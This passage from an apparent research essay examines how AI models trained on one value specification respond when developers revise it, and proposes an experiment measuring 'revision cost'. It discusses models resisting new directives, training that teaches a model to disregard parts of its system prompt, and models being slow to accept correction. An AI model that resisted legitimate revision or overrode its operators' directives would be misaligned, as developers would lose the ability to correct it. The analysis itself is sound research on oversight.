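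Even with the text in front of them, three models judging compliance reached an agreement of only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Training can't reliably teach a distinction that the judges can't agree on. The model will still learn something in these cases, but what it learns will depend on incidental details of the data, just as training on the cheese conversations alone would have left the choice of value to chance.

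### When the specification changes

Specifications change often. In its October 2026 revision, OpenAI dropped most of its guidance on style, including whole sections on curiosity and love of humanity. According to Mowshowitz, it also let users override a principle about controlling side effects that nobody could override before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text and is testing new ways to teach the values. A model trained on the old text keeps behaving as it did until someone retrains it.

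A model that generalises well from its old specification won't necessarily adopt a new one easily. Suppose the developer described by Li and colleagues decides to replace affordability with American culture. A model that learned only cheese preferences has no wider habits to unlearn, whereas one that learned to value affordability also prefers cheap art and transport, so the revision has to change its choices in areas that neither the old nor the new examples cover. But if all those choices depend on one value, changing that value might change them all at once.

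The reasons a model learns for a rule can also help or hinder a revision. For example, a model might learn to put the user first because people who confide in it must be able to rely on it. The hospital's directive to put outsiders first would then conflict with both the rule and the reason, and the model can extend the reason to situations the rule never covered. A model that had only memorised the rule would have less basis for resisting. If the reason were instead that people shouldn't come to harm, it would support the directive. Whether reasons help therefore depends on how many of them the old and new specifications share.

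Editing the constitution in a model's prompt doesn't always override the values it learned in training. In their earlier work on Reflect, Bell and colleagues argued that a developer can easily update a model's values with such edits. But when they replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in Tulu's constitution and gave the model 500 hostile prompts, its average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68 out of 5. Its tone became more combative, though it still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests. Because the reversal was so extreme, the result is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary revisions.

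Some safety training creates this resistance on purpose. Kutasov and colleagues found that misconduct fell further when the training examples paired an ethical answer with a system prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to reach its goals. Such examples teach a model to disregard part of its system prompt, but not necessarily which parts. A model that generalised too broadly could also disregard a legitimate but unusual directive like the hospital's. Models already have trouble following directives that go against trained habits, and thorough training on a specification instils many such habits.

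Developers have more options than the hospital because they can retrain the model. The two Qwen models in the email-agent test had already been instruction-tuned, so midtraining can evidently add new values to a finished model. But those models probably had no detailed specification that conflicted with the new one. Google DeepMind got better results by starting again from a pretrained model, which avoids most of the previously trained behavior but costs more.

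Starting again still requires a steerable model to write the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write them with part of the constitution in its prompt, and Google DeepMind used Gemini 3.1 Pro with the desired traits in its system prompt. After a revision, the model writing the new examples will usually have been trained on the old specification. If it follows the new text poorly when given it in a prompt, its examples will partly reflect the old specification, and the next model will learn from them.

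The choice of training examples also matters. *SpecAlign* (2026) is for developers who have to adapt an existing model to a new or updated specification. It uses the document to generate pairs of answers, one that complies with it and one that violates it. If the old and new specifications disagree in 5% of situations, only about 500 of 10,000 randomly chosen examples will show the model what has changed. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many examples in OpenAI's revised text have answers so obvious that they don't show what the company wants in hard cases. A developer should find the situations where the versions disagree and train mostly on those, with enough of the others to keep the model from overcorrecting.

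A specification that relies on judgment might need fewer revisions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that such a specification is in principle more robust when circumstances change. *The Specification Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic, because the meaning of words such as "harm" can change as people use AI, while the text and the training stay fixed. Both arguments concern a world that changes while the specification stays the same. If the developer changes its mind about the values, a model that applies the old ones with good judgment may reach the wrong answer more consistently.

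One partial remedy is to train openness to revision as an explicit principle. OpenAI's new text includes a section on supporting oversight, correction and shutdown. A model that accepts correction should at least not try to prevent retraining. But it may still be slow to adopt new values, just as a person can sincerely agree to a new policy and still act from habit.

The cheese experiment offers a cheap way to test this directly. Researchers could take the model trained to value affordability and train it on the documents about American culture, followed by examples where the two values disagree. A fresh copy of the base model would get the same training. The cost of the old specification would be

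revision cost = examples the old model needs ÷ examples the fresh model needs

with both models trained until they make the new choice equally often in held-out domains. A result of 3 would mean that the old training had tripled the work, and a result below 1 would mean that it had helped. Repeating this with several versions of the old training, from cheese alone to rules with full reasons, would show whether the versions that generalise best are also the hardest to revise. The researchers should also put the new specification in each model's prompt without any retraining, because that is the only kind of revision a hospital can make.
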